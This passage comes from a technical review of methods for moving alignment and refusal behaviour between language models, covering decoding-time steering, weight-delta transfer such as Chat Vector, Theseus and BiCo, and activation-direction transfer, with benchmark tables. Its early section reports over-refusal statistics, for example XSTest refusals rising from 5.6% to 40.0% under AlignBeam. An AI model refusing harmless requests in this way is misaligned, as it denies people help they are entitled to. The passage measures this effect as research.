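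The base model's scores look high because the judges count incoherent text as safe. Even so, AlignBeam comes close to direct tuning on plain requests but falls far short on disguised ones. Chawla and colleagues explain that AlignBeam steers only the opening of a response, so harm that appears later gets through. The small donor may also fail to recognise disguised requests, which would be a weakness of the donor rather than of the transfer. We can't tell whether it does, because the paper doesn't report the donor's own scores.

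A considerable drawback is increased over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution, Llama's refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The set also contains prompts that a model should refuse, so some of that increase may be correct. On OR-Bench-Hard, which has only harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3%.

### How much comes from the donor's tuning

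In one control on Llama 3.1 8B, Chawla and colleagues varied how many tokens they chose by mixing, with $\alpha$ at 0.85. Choosing only the first token this way raised AdvBench refusals from 17.5% to 30.4%. Mixing for three more tokens raised refusals to 92.7%, and mixing for twenty raised them to 97.3%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few tokens, which is relevant to how shallow alignment is.

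Another control replaced the tuned donor with its own base model.

| Test | Llama alone | Untuned donor | Tuned donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, requests with added context | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% |

On AdvBench, two thirds of the gain appeared with an untuned donor. The difference between the last two columns, which is the closest this experiment comes to isolating an alignment delta, ranges from 25 to 40 points. This effect is substantial but much smaller than the headline result.

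Chawla and colleagues attribute the rest to the search among three candidates, but their other results make this doubtful. Without the judge, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%. With the search but only the first token mixed, it was just 30.4%. A more likely explanation is that the untuned Qwen donor already refused many harmful requests, as the Qwen3 8B base model did. The main runs also gave the donor a two-line safety prompt, and removing it lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench's standard requests from 80.2% to 66.5%.

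The most damaging comparison for AlignBeam is with a baseline in which the reply began with the fixed phrase "I cannot comply with that request because" and Llama generated the rest.

| Test | Fixed phrase | AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, requests with added context | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 63.0% | 61.4% |
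| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| JailbreakBench's harmless requests | 29.0% | 26.0% |

The phrase contains no information from a donor, yet it produced more refusals than AlignBeam on all four harmful sets and only slightly more on the harmless ones. If the donor contributed good judgment about when to refuse, AlignBeam should have had a clear advantage on harmless requests. However, the fixed phrase is on the list of refusals, and the paper doesn't explain why the harmless sets then score well below 100%, which makes the comparison less reliable than it appears. If the comparison holds, AlignBeam shows that a base model will continue a refusal it didn't start, which is a much weaker result than showing that alignment has transferred.

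AlignBeam also compares its method with proxy-tuning on models that share a vocabulary. The donor had half a billion parameters, and the recipient was the Qwen2.5 7B base model. Before any intervention, judges rated 47.3% of replies to HarmBench's standard requests safe. Proxy-tuning raised this to 62.3%, and AlignBeam raised it to 80.2%. The two methods were nearly equal on XSTest. A delta from a small model may therefore transfer less refusal than the small model itself would, even when the tokenizers match. However, AlignBeam also had the help of its judge.

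### Borrowing words

Models can also exchange whole words instead of token scores. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues from the longer text. Because words end at spaces, the two models can use different tokenizers. This method, too, uses a whole tuned model rather than a delta.

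The threshold works because base models tend to be unsure where tuning makes a difference. In one comparison, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where tuning had substantially changed the choice of token, while selecting only 11% of all positions. The small model mostly adds openings, numbering and transitions, such as "Great" or "Here", and its words usually make up about a tenth of the answer.

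In the test across families, Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B Instruct each nudged the Gemma 2 27B base model. Fei and colleagues emphasise that Gemma nudged by Llama beat the tuned Llama 2 70B, but the tuned Gemma 2 27B, whose scores appear elsewhere in the paper, is a fairer comparison.

| System | GSM8K | Recovered share | MMLU | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B base | 6.7 | – | 17.7 | – |
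| Nudged by Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 74.6 | 86% | 66.8 | 86% |
| Nudged by Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.3 | 74% | 67.0 | 86% |
| Nudged by OLMo 7B Instruct | 43.3 | 47% | 64.4 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B tuned | 85.4 | – | 75.1 | – |

Changing the donor's model family barely lowers the MMLU score but lowers the GSM8K score more. Donor quality could explain the larger drop, since the small Gemma alone solves 63.8% of the GSM8K problems, while Llama solves 25.5% and OLMo 14.1%. All three combinations score higher than their donors, so the large model contributes.

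The low starting scores are again mostly due to format. Gemma 2 27B averaged 12.4% over eleven benchmarks with a plain instruction. Adding the one-page URIAL prompt, which includes three worked examples, raised this to 59.8%. Nudging by the small Gemma raised it to 70.3%, so the prompt alone gave about four fifths of nudging's gain. But the prompt was less reliable across model families. It made the OLMo 7B base model refuse harmless questions and cut its average from 28.9% to 16.2%, while nudging raised it to 40.8%.

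Nudging, which uses a few words from a tuned model, also beat proxy-tuning, which applies a delta to every token, by 5 to 10 points in each of three families. Fei and colleagues also found large safety gains, but they tested safety only with donor and recipient from the same family. The tests across families covered only mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

Later work has varied how much text the tuned model writes and when it intervenes. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small tuned model writes the opening and the large base model writes the rest. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a reward only where the model is unsure. Steering 20% of the tokens was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat their heavily tuned versions, though the useful range across models extended to 80%. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*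 (2026) also steers sparsely and accounts for uncertainty.

Other results suggest that not every tuned model is a suitable donor. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) tested many pairings and found that performance varied dramatically with the guide, with some guides leaving the recipient worse off than the base model alone. When the recipient is a specialist, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) suggests a likely cause is that a guide without the specialist's knowledge may interrupt exactly where that knowledge matters.

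### Scoring passages with a real delta

Weak-to-strong search, by Zhou and colleagues, does use a delta, the donor's implicit reward for a stretch of text. It keeps several partial answers, samples a few continuations of each from the recipient, scores them with that reward, and repeats with the best. A typical setting is four partial answers, with four five-token continuations of each.

A search that chooses among short passages can reach a refusal more easily than one that chooses among complete replies, because it can keep a good opening and build on it. But the recipient model still has to produce that opening. If 5% of its samples start with a refusal, the chance that at least one of sixteen will do so is 56%. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 1.6%.

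In one experiment, weak-to-strong search used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to steer Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards positive film reviews and better summaries. On summaries, it beat the other methods that leave the large model untrained, and came close to direct tuning for most of the models it steered. This shows a preference transferring across tokenizers into base models, but favouring positive reviews is a simple preference, and the base models could already write such text.

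The experiment on general instructions used recipients that were already tuned. With a 7B donor pair, Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned donor itself wins only about 10%, so the recipients weren't simply imitating it, which makes this result better evidence for the delta than many larger gains. But the experiment tests only a refinement of existing behaviour, because the untuned half of the donor pair had already learned to follow instructions and the delta covered only the last stage of tuning. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a pretrained model could replace that untuned half, and they didn't measure refusal.

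### What the methods cost to run

| Method | What the donor contributes | Cost compared with the recipient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning through bytes | a delta at every byte | about 4.8 times for the recipient, plus the donor pair |
| AlignBeam, three candidates | a tuned model's scores for the opening | 4.6 to 6.6 times |
| AlignBeam, one candidate | the same, without a judge | about 2 times |
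| Nudging, with caching | about a tenth of the words | about 1.15 times |
| Weak-to-strong search, sixteen candidates | a delta as a score on passages | sixteen times as many sampled tokens, plus scoring |

Generating text byte by byte is slow mainly because the model runs about once per letter instead of once per token. Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes this way and 2.85 seconds normally. Chawla and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.4 to 3.2 times even for the fixed phrase, which should add almost no time, so their figures for AlignBeam may include overhead from the test software. Nudging is the fastest method because the small model runs only when the large model's next-token prediction is uncertain. In a version without caching, it took 286 seconds on 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 5,330 for proxy-tuning.

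The delta can also be used to generate training data, so that the extra computation happens only once. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a tuned model with its base version while generating text, then trains other models on that text. The paper argues that the text captures the chat vector and can transfer it to a model of any size or architecture. Text needs no conversion between tokenizers, and the trained recipient runs at its normal speed. But this method requires training the recipient, and avoiding that training is the main attraction of a delta.

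## Can differences in weights carry alignment between separately trained models?

A weight delta would be the most convenient way to transfer alignment, because the recipient then runs at its normal speed without the donor model. This works well when both models descend from one pretraining run. Between separately pretrained models, the raw delta has no useful effect or does damage, and the best conversion method recovers about half of the gain from direct tuning, a figure measured on image classifiers. There seems to be no published test of moving a preference-tuning weight delta from one language-model family to another.

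### Adding a chat model's delta to a relative

The idea became popular as a way to build assistants in languages other than English. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the weight difference, or delta, between Meta's tuned Llama 2 Chat and the base model. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10. The model with the added delta scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for one fine-tuned directly on about 80,000 Chinese examples. In a second Chinese model built on Llama 2, direct fine-tuning scored higher, at 7.58 compared with 7.07 for the delta. Fine-tuning and then adding the delta gave the best result in both models.

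The delta also made the model less toxic. On Chinese translations of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1 fell from 0.16 to 0.07 with the delta and to 0.09 with direct fine-tuning. That is a recovered share of 129%, but the comparison favors the delta because Meta's tuning included RLHF and the direct fine-tuning didn't. Adding the delta after the Chinese pretraining also worked better than starting from Llama 2 Chat and continuing its pretraining in Chinese, which gave a score of 0.11.

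*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei et al., 2025) applied the same arithmetic to mathematical reasoning. The donor was s1-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked chains of reasoning, and the recipient was a Japanese model from the same Qwen line. On 30 competition problems translated into Japanese, the recipient improved from 4 correct answers to 10, while the donor got 9. This is weak evidence that alignment transfers, because the tuning used demonstrations of mathematics rather than preferences, the recipient was already an assistant, and the result comes from one run that counted any response containing the right number as correct.

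Lin and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.0 and 3.1 allow a better comparison, because Meta tuned both models. The table shows the results of adding the older model's delta to the newer base model. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Plus 3.0 delta | Llama 3.1 tuned | Recovered share | Donor (Llama 3.0 tuned) |
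|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% | 81.1 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% | 28.8 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% | 31.5 |

Despite the 34% on MATH, the delta carried over the full benefit of the older tuning, since the last column shows that the recipient ended up slightly better than the donor. The reverse experiment supports this reading. With the delta from Llama 3.1, the Llama 3.0 base model rose from 17.3 to 44.7 on MATH, far above the 28.8 of Meta's own tuned Llama 3.0. Within this pair, the score depends mostly on which tuning the model received and hardly at all on the base model.

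Meta's tuning mixes several methods, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Lin and colleagues came closer in another experiment using Tülu 3, a series of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with one version saved after supervised fine-tuning and another after DPO. They subtracted the Llama 3.1 base model from each version and added the differences to Llama 3.0.

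| Test | Llama 3.0 base | Plus supervised delta | Plus DPO delta | Donor after supervised tuning | Donor after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 34.5 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 71.8 | 81.1 | 76.2 | 84.1 |

The DPO stage added 9.7 points to the donor's IFEval score and 13.8 to the recipient's, so the gain from preference tuning transferred in full. This is the clearest demonstration that a preference-tuning delta can work in a model it wasn't trained in. However, the two models are closely related, and the tests cover instruction following and problem solving but not refusal or over-refusal.

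### How far a delta travels along one training run

Plain addition of a delta requires a shared lineage, but that is not always enough. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and added each resulting delta to the other four checkpoints. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of a short second stage on higher-quality data. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the recipients in columns.

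| Delta added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 scores higher with the delta from a neighbouring checkpoint (77.1) than with its own tuning (75.5), a recovered share of 116%. But the delta from checkpoint 1 lowers checkpoint 4's score from 64.5 to 27.5, a recovered share of minus 330%, so a delta can harm a later checkpoint of the same model.

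Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear mode connectivity. The first three checkpoints seem to lie in one connected region and the last two in another. They infer these regions from the transfer scores rather than measuring the barrier between them, so the explanation is plausible but not independently tested. It also doesn't explain why the early checkpoints gain so little even from their neighbours' deltas. Checkpoint 1 recovers at most 18% of its possible gain and checkpoint 3 at most 43%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a base model has to reach a certain level of ability before it can use a transferred delta.

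Further fine-tuning can reverse the damage. When checkpoint 5 was given the harmful delta from checkpoint 1 and then fine-tuned on the same mathematics data, it reached 78.6%, three points above ordinary fine-tuning. A poor transfer can therefore still be a decent starting point for training, though using it this way loses the advantage of avoiding training.

Instruction following seems to transfer to earlier checkpoints better than mathematical skill does. When Lin and colleagues added the DPO delta from the finished OLMo 2 7B to checkpoint 3, IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.0, close to the finished tuned model's 73.2. On GSM8K, the same delta raised the score only from 24.4 to 40.4, while the finished tuned model scores 82.5. The portability view predicts this difference, since following instructions should depend less on the recipient model than solving problems does.

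Even instruction following barely transferred to a checkpoint from so early in pretraining that it was still guessing on MMLU. Adding the DPO delta raised its IFEval score only from 12.2 to 13.7, and its MMLU score fell from 25.0 to 1.3, well below chance. The checkpoint may have lacked the abilities that the delta acts on, or its weights may still have been too far from their final values. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody tuned that checkpoint directly.

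*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also finds that deltas don't always transfer between related models. It fine-tunes a base model and adds the resulting weight delta to versions of that model that have already been tuned further. This worked for some versions but not others, and it worked more reliably when the borrowed delta pointed in nearly the same direction as the one the version would have learned itself. Using this similarity to predict success requires computing the version's own delta, which takes the training that the transfer was meant to avoid.

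### Raw and reordered deltas between separate runs

Nearly all the evidence on separately pretrained models comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. A CLIP model can sort pictures into categories it never trained on by comparing each picture with the category names, and fine-tuning improves its accuracy. Researchers fine-tune one CLIP model on a task, transfer the delta to another, and measure how much of the improvement carries over. The usual benchmark has eight tasks, including classifying satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

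The most controlled test, in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, uses two models with the same architecture trained on different sets of captioned images, DataComp-XL and LAION-2B. Fine-tuning the recipient directly raises its score from 60.31% to 92.32%, a gain of 32.01 points. Adding the other model's raw delta raises it by 0.28 points.

Raw addition can do more harm than that number indicates, because the experimenters chose the size of each delta on validation data and could shrink a bad one until it did almost nothing. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, repeated the test with the delta at full size, and accuracy fell by 7.95 points. Rinaldi and colleagues also saw drops of up to 22 points on single tasks with raw deltas. Such drops would be expected if the numbering of units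 is arbitrary.

Reordering the units helps only a little. TransFusion, Rinaldi and colleagues' method of matching heads and then units, needs no data. In their experiments, it turned the losses into gains of 0.2 to 5.0 points, and with the text half of CLIP it raised near-chance scores on four language tasks by 2.5 to 6.5 points. On the eight-task benchmark, it gains 1.14 of the 32.01 points. Permutation is therefore part of the problem, but it doesn't explain most of the difference between two separately trained transformers.

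GradFix, the method of *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, leaves the numbering alone and deletes the entries that look harmful. It computes the gradient $g$ of the task's loss in the recipient from a few labelled examples. It then keeps an entry $\tau_i$ of the delta only if moving that weight in that direction should lower the loss:

$$\tau_i' = \begin{cases}\tau_i & \text{if } \tau_i\, g_i < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

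To first order, the loss changes by the sum of $g_i\tau_i'$. GradFix keeps only the negative terms, so a small enough step must reduce the loss. With 20 labelled examples per category, it gains 13.37 points, or 42% of the gain from direct tuning.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the donor. The first-order argument does not depend on $\tau$ coming from a tuned model. A random vector put through the same mask would also lower the loss, because the signs come from the recipient's own gradient. GradFix is therefore partly an ordinary training step with step sizes taken from $\tau$.

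The mask also can't move a change to the correct weight. In the earlier toy network, the raw delta is applied to the wrong unit of the reordered copy, the one for negative inputs. That unit is inactive when the input is 3, so the gradient there is zero and the mask removes the entry. This prevents the damage, but the weight that should have changed stays unchanged.

### Moving the effect instead of the numbers

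*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* introduces Theseus, a method for finding weight changes that have the same effect on the recipient's activations as tuning had on the donor's. It works on one linear layer at a time. A linear layer turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$, so if tuning changes the donor's weights by $\tau_A$, the output changes by $\tau_A x$.

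The two models' outputs have different axes and possibly different lengths, so one can't compare these changes directly. One can compare inner products, which don't depend on the choice of axes. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$ in a set of sample inputs, Theseus considers how far the change at $i$ points along the original output at $j$:

$$G_{ij} = (\tau x_i)\cdot y_j$$

The aim is a recipient delta $\tau_B$ that gives the same table of numbers as $\tau_A$ gives in the donor.

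Two Procrustes maps connect the models, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs:

$$x_B \approx T_{\text{in}}\,x_A, \qquad y_B \approx T_{\text{out}}\,y_A$$

Suppose the recipient is at least as wide as the donor. The maps then preserve all lengths and angles, so that $T^\top T = I$ for both. Substituting them into the recipient's table gives

$$(\tau_B T_{\text{in}}\,x_{A,i})\cdot(T_{\text{out}}\,y_{A,j}) = (T_{\text{out}}^\top \tau_B T_{\text{in}}\,x_{A,i})\cdot y_{A,j}$$

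This equals the donor's entry $(\tau_A x_{A,i})\cdot y_{A,j}$ whenever $T_{\text{out}}^\top \tau_B T_{\text{in}} = \tau_A$. The smallest delta that satisfies the condition is

$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}^\top$$

as one can check by substitution, since both products $T^\top T$ cancel. From right to left, the formula carries the recipient's input into the donor's space, applies the donor's change there and carries the result back.

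In the toy network, the donor's delta for the output weights is $(1, 0)$. The hidden activations of the two networks are the same numbers in the opposite order, so $T_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix that swaps them, and $T_{\text{out}}$ is 1. The formula gives $\tau_B = (0, 1)$, which changes the correct weight. Theseus can undo permutations as a special case. It can also handle a donor unit whose role is spread over several units in the recipient, which reordering units can't do.

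Restricting the solution to rotations keeps the converted delta the same size as the original. Solving for $\tau_B$ by unrestricted least squares fits the sample inputs at least as well, but it leaves rarely used directions unconstrained, and small errors there become very large weights. In a test with 64 sample images, the least-squares solution lowered the recipient's accuracy from 58.8% to 52.3%, while Theseus raised it to 66.6%.

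On the eight tasks with matching architectures, Theseus's gains range from 11.09 points with one example per category to 15.16 with twenty. The larger gain is a recovered share of 47%, which may be slightly too high. Three of the recipient's eight starting scores are almost identical to those of a different recipient in the same paper. Son and colleagues report higher values for these three scores, which would reduce the share to about 44%.

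Theseus also works between models of different shapes, where a delta can't be added directly to the recipient's weights. Moving deltas to a wider CLIP model recovers 34% of the possible gain, and moving them from a wider to a narrower one recovers up to 38%. For a recipient that was wider and had twice as many layers, the experimenters inserted an averaged layer after each of the donor's layers. This reduced the donor's classification accuracy to 8.5%, but the converted delta recovered 32% of the possible gain.

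The width experiment included a control that most transfer claims lack, a random update sent through the same fitted maps. The random update gained at most 0.4 points, while the real delta gained 5.8 to 7.9 under the same conditions. The benefit therefore comes from what the donor learned, not from the maps or from disturbing the recipient's weights.

### Matching gradients as well as activations

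Son and colleagues argue that activations are the wrong guide for the output side of a layer. A step of gradient descent on a linear layer changes its weights by the product of two things, the gradient $g_t$ at the layer's output and the activation $x_t$ at its input. Over a whole training run these steps add up to the delta:

$$\tau = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t\, x_t^\top$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The rows of $\tau$ therefore live in the space of output gradients, which can have a different structure from the outputs themselves. Their method, BiCo, keeps the formula $T_{\text{out}}\tau_A T_{\text{in}}^\top$ but fits $T_{\text{out}}$ on gradients that both untuned models produce for the same labelled examples.

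The change makes a large difference. The table compares the methods on the matching architectures. Methods that use data get five labelled examples per category. The first column of results comes from the Theseus experiments and the second from Son and colleagues' rerun, in which direct tuning gains 30.69 points.

| Method | Original test: points gained | Recovered share | Rerun: points gained | Recovered share |
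|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw addition | 0.28 | 1% | −7.95 | −26% |
| TransFusion | 1.14 | 4% | 1.55 | 5% |
| GradFix | 13.02 | 41% | 8.64 | 28% |
| Theseus | 13.42 | 42% | 6.69 | 22% |
| BiCo | – | – | 17.81 | 58% |

Theseus does only half as well in the rerun. One likely reason is that its inventors chose the size of the delta on validation data, while Son and colleagues didn't tune any method. Researchers also tend to get better benchmark results from their own method than from a rival's. Raw addition, reordering and the more flexible methods rank in the same order in both columns, and that ranking is the more dependable result.

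BiCo keeps most of its advantage when the shapes differ. It recovers 54% when the recipient is wider and 47% when the recipient is both wider and deeper. The 47% is recalculated here from the eight individual scores because the printed average for the untouched recipient doesn't match them. Theseus recovers 9% by the same calculation.

Testing each half of the method separately suggests why reordering and rotation of the inputs alone do so little. With 100 sample images, matching only the inputs left the recipient at 61.2%, slightly below its starting point of 62.2%. Matching only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and matching both gave 79.7%. Son and colleagues also found that the two CLIP models arrange the same images in much the same way but along unrelated axes, which fits the middle view.

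Using gradients requires a loss to differentiate, and therefore examples of the desired behaviour. For a classifier, these are a few labelled pictures. For preference tuning, they would presumably be a few hundred comparisons of answers, far fewer than a full tuning run requires.

### From image classifiers to language models

The evidence from language models is more limited and mostly concerns T5, an older family of Google models in which an encoder processes the text and a decoder generates the answer. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* moves deltas from the T5-3B encoder to the T5-Large encoder. Most of the tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

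In the main result, accuracy rises from 57.9% to 79.9%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning, so the transfer recovers 73% of the gain. But part of that result comes from training a new classifier on top of the recipient with 640 labelled examples. In a stricter test that reuses the donor's classifier and trains nothing, accuracy rises from 42.4% to as much as 58.8%, compared with 91.1% for direct tuning, which is 34% of the gain. This is close to the figures for images, so fine-tuning doesn't seem harder to transfer for language than for vision, at least within one model family and with one tokenizer.

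Only one of these experiments has the recipient model generate text. It transfers a news-summarization delta from Flan-T5 to T5 v1.1 and, in the best setting, raises a score for overlap with human summaries from 0.105 to 0.144. Direct tuning reaches 0.282, so the transfer recovers 22% of the gain. Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned descendant of T5 v1.1, so this transfer is within a lineage. The low recovery is discouraging for anyone hoping to move a conversational habit between families, since adding the delta unchanged does much better between the two Llamas.

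Newer language models from different architectures appear in Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, but their method moves something else. It records both models' activations on a small set of texts and calculates how strongly each unit in one correlates with each unit in the other. *Optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, then produces a table $Q$ of soft matches between units, and a second table matches the layers. For a pair of matched layers, the transported weights are

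$$Q_{\text{out}}\,W_B\,Q_{\text{in}}^\top$$

where $W_B$ stands for the source model's weights. The form is the same as in Theseus, with tables of matches in place of rotations. The method blends the result into the recipient's most active units and leaves the others alone.

Unlike a weight delta, $W_B$ contains all of the source's weights, including what it learned in pretraining. Cui and colleagues aim to transfer knowledge from large models to small ones for languages such as Malay and Cantonese, and they report consistent improvements over the small models. Some of their results also involve training the recipient after the merge. If a merged model became more polite, one couldn't tell whether this came from the source's preference tuning or its larger training corpus. One could apply the same formula to a weight delta, but that would be a new experiment. Entries of $Q$ can't be negative,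 so the method would also miss any unit whose counterpart in the recipient works with the opposite sign.

### What the tokenizer adds to the difficulty

For weight deltas, a different tokenizer is a smaller obstacle than a different pretraining run. Only the embedding matrix and the output head refer to the vocabulary directly, with one row for each token. The layers between them do not use token IDs. When the vocabularies differ, the rows have no counterparts in the other model, so their part of the delta must be left out.

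*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) shows that the two difficulties can be separated. It trains an auxiliary network that generates new embedding rows for any tokenizer. A network trained for a base model also works on tuned versions of it, which keep most of their behaviour after the tokenizer is swapped. The tuned behaviour must therefore be stored largely in the middle layers and survive a change in how text is split into tokens. If a delta fails to transfer from Llama to Qwen, the tokenizer alone is unlikely to be the reason.

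This also suggests that one could first give the donor and its base model the recipient's tokenizer, so that all three models read the same tokens at the same positions. Fitting a map such as $T_{\text{in}}$ would then no longer require matching positions across different tokenizations. The change would not reduce the differences that come from pretraining.

Another way around the tokenizer is to transfer the change through training data, as *TiTok* (2025) does for LoRA updates. It compares the donor's predictions with and without the update to find the tokens where the update matters most, then trains the recipient on text selected that way. The recipient learns the behaviour afresh in its own weights, so TiTok's success shows that the donor's knowledge is useful to another model but leaves open whether the weight change itself can be transferred.

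### The experiment that is still missing

In these experiments, only Huang and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues in some cases, transfer a delta that includes preference tuning, and both do so within a lineage. The experiments that transfer a delta between separately pretrained models all use one trained for classification. There are reasons to doubt that one can simply combine these two kinds of evidence.

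In image classification, a converted delta that delivers half the change will still move many pictures into the right category. A conversation consists of hundreds of consecutive choices, so half the change may not produce half the behaviour. When Huang and colleagues added their chat vector to the second Chinese model at half strength, the grade was 4.61 instead of 7.07. If a conversion between families also delivered about half of the delta, the resulting model might mostly fail to behave like an assistant. Refusal could transfer better or worse, depending on how abruptly it appears as the delta's strength increases.

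*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a safety patch for open models, provides direct evidence that refusal uses unrelated axes in different families. It compares the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model at the same relative depth and finds a cosine similarity of about −0.05, so the two directions are almost perpendicular. A raw weight change that strengthened refusal in Llama would act on something else in Qwen. A conversion could still succeed, because the two CLIP models also had unrelated axes before the maps corrected for the difference.

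The models needed for a proper test are already public. Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B come from separately pretrained base models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and were tuned with broadly the same recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Their tokenizers have a common ancestor. A researcher could take the DPO delta from Tülu, convert it with Theseus or BiCo and add it to the OLMo 2 base model. The unmodified base model scores 23.0 on IFEval and the directly tuned one 73.2, so the transfer could be measured by the share of that gap it recovers. A random delta converted with the same maps would serve as the control, and refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests would show whether anything beyond instruction following had transferred.

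## Can activation directions carry alignment between model families?

Researchers have transferred activation directions between model families more often than they have transferred weight deltas. They have moved directions for refusal, emotions and step-by-step reasoning between separately pretrained language models, and one team has moved a safety direction from language models into image generators. But most of the recipient models had already had preference tuning. The clearest experiment with base models as recipients tested reasoning rather than refusal, and a short prompt worked about as well. A direction from one family can change how a model in another behaves, but there is little evidence yet that it can align a model that isn't already aligned.

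### How researchers move a direction

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, start from pairs of prompts that differ in one unsafe detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. They compute the direction $s$ as the usual difference in means, the donor's average activation on the safe prompts minus its average on the unsafe ones.

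The safe and unsafe prompts in each pair need to be similar, because if the safe prompts were about gardening and the unsafe ones about crime, $s$ would mostly reflect the difference in topic.

Next comes a map $M$ from the donor's activation space to the recipient's, which Poppi and colleagues fit on harmless texts only. The mapped vector $Ms$ may have the wrong length, because the map never saw the kind of difference that $s$ describes. They therefore keep its orientation and reset its length:

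$$s' = \beta\,\lVert s\rVert\,\frac{Ms}{\lVert Ms\rVert}$$

where $\beta$ is the typical length of the recipient's activations on the harmless texts divided by that of the donor's. If those lengths are 120 and 30, then $\beta$ is 4, and a donor direction of length 6 becomes a recipient direction of length 24. The last step adds $\alpha s'$ to the recipient's activations at every token, with $\alpha$ setting the strength.

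The rescaling can hide a failure. When the map shrinks an unfamiliar direction almost to zero, dividing by $\lVert Ms\rVert$ scales what remains back up to full strength, so the recipient is steered strongly in a direction that could be meaningless. Sending a random direction through the same map is therefore a useful control.

### When the map rebuilds the recipient's own direction

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Chat Vector*, report what looks like nearly perfect transfer in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each model serving as donor and recipient for the other two. They tested eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, happiness and fear.

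To test refusal, they gave the recipient 50 questions, each with two possible answers, and measured the probability it assigned to the refusal. The table shows this probability in percent. The last two columns show results with the donor's direction, the first using a map fitted on the refusal texts and the second using a map fitted on texts about a different concept.

| Recipient | Donor | No direction | Recipient's own direction | Donor's, refusal map | Donor's, unrelated map |
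|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Qwen2 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2 | Llama 2 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | 76.6 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | 76.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

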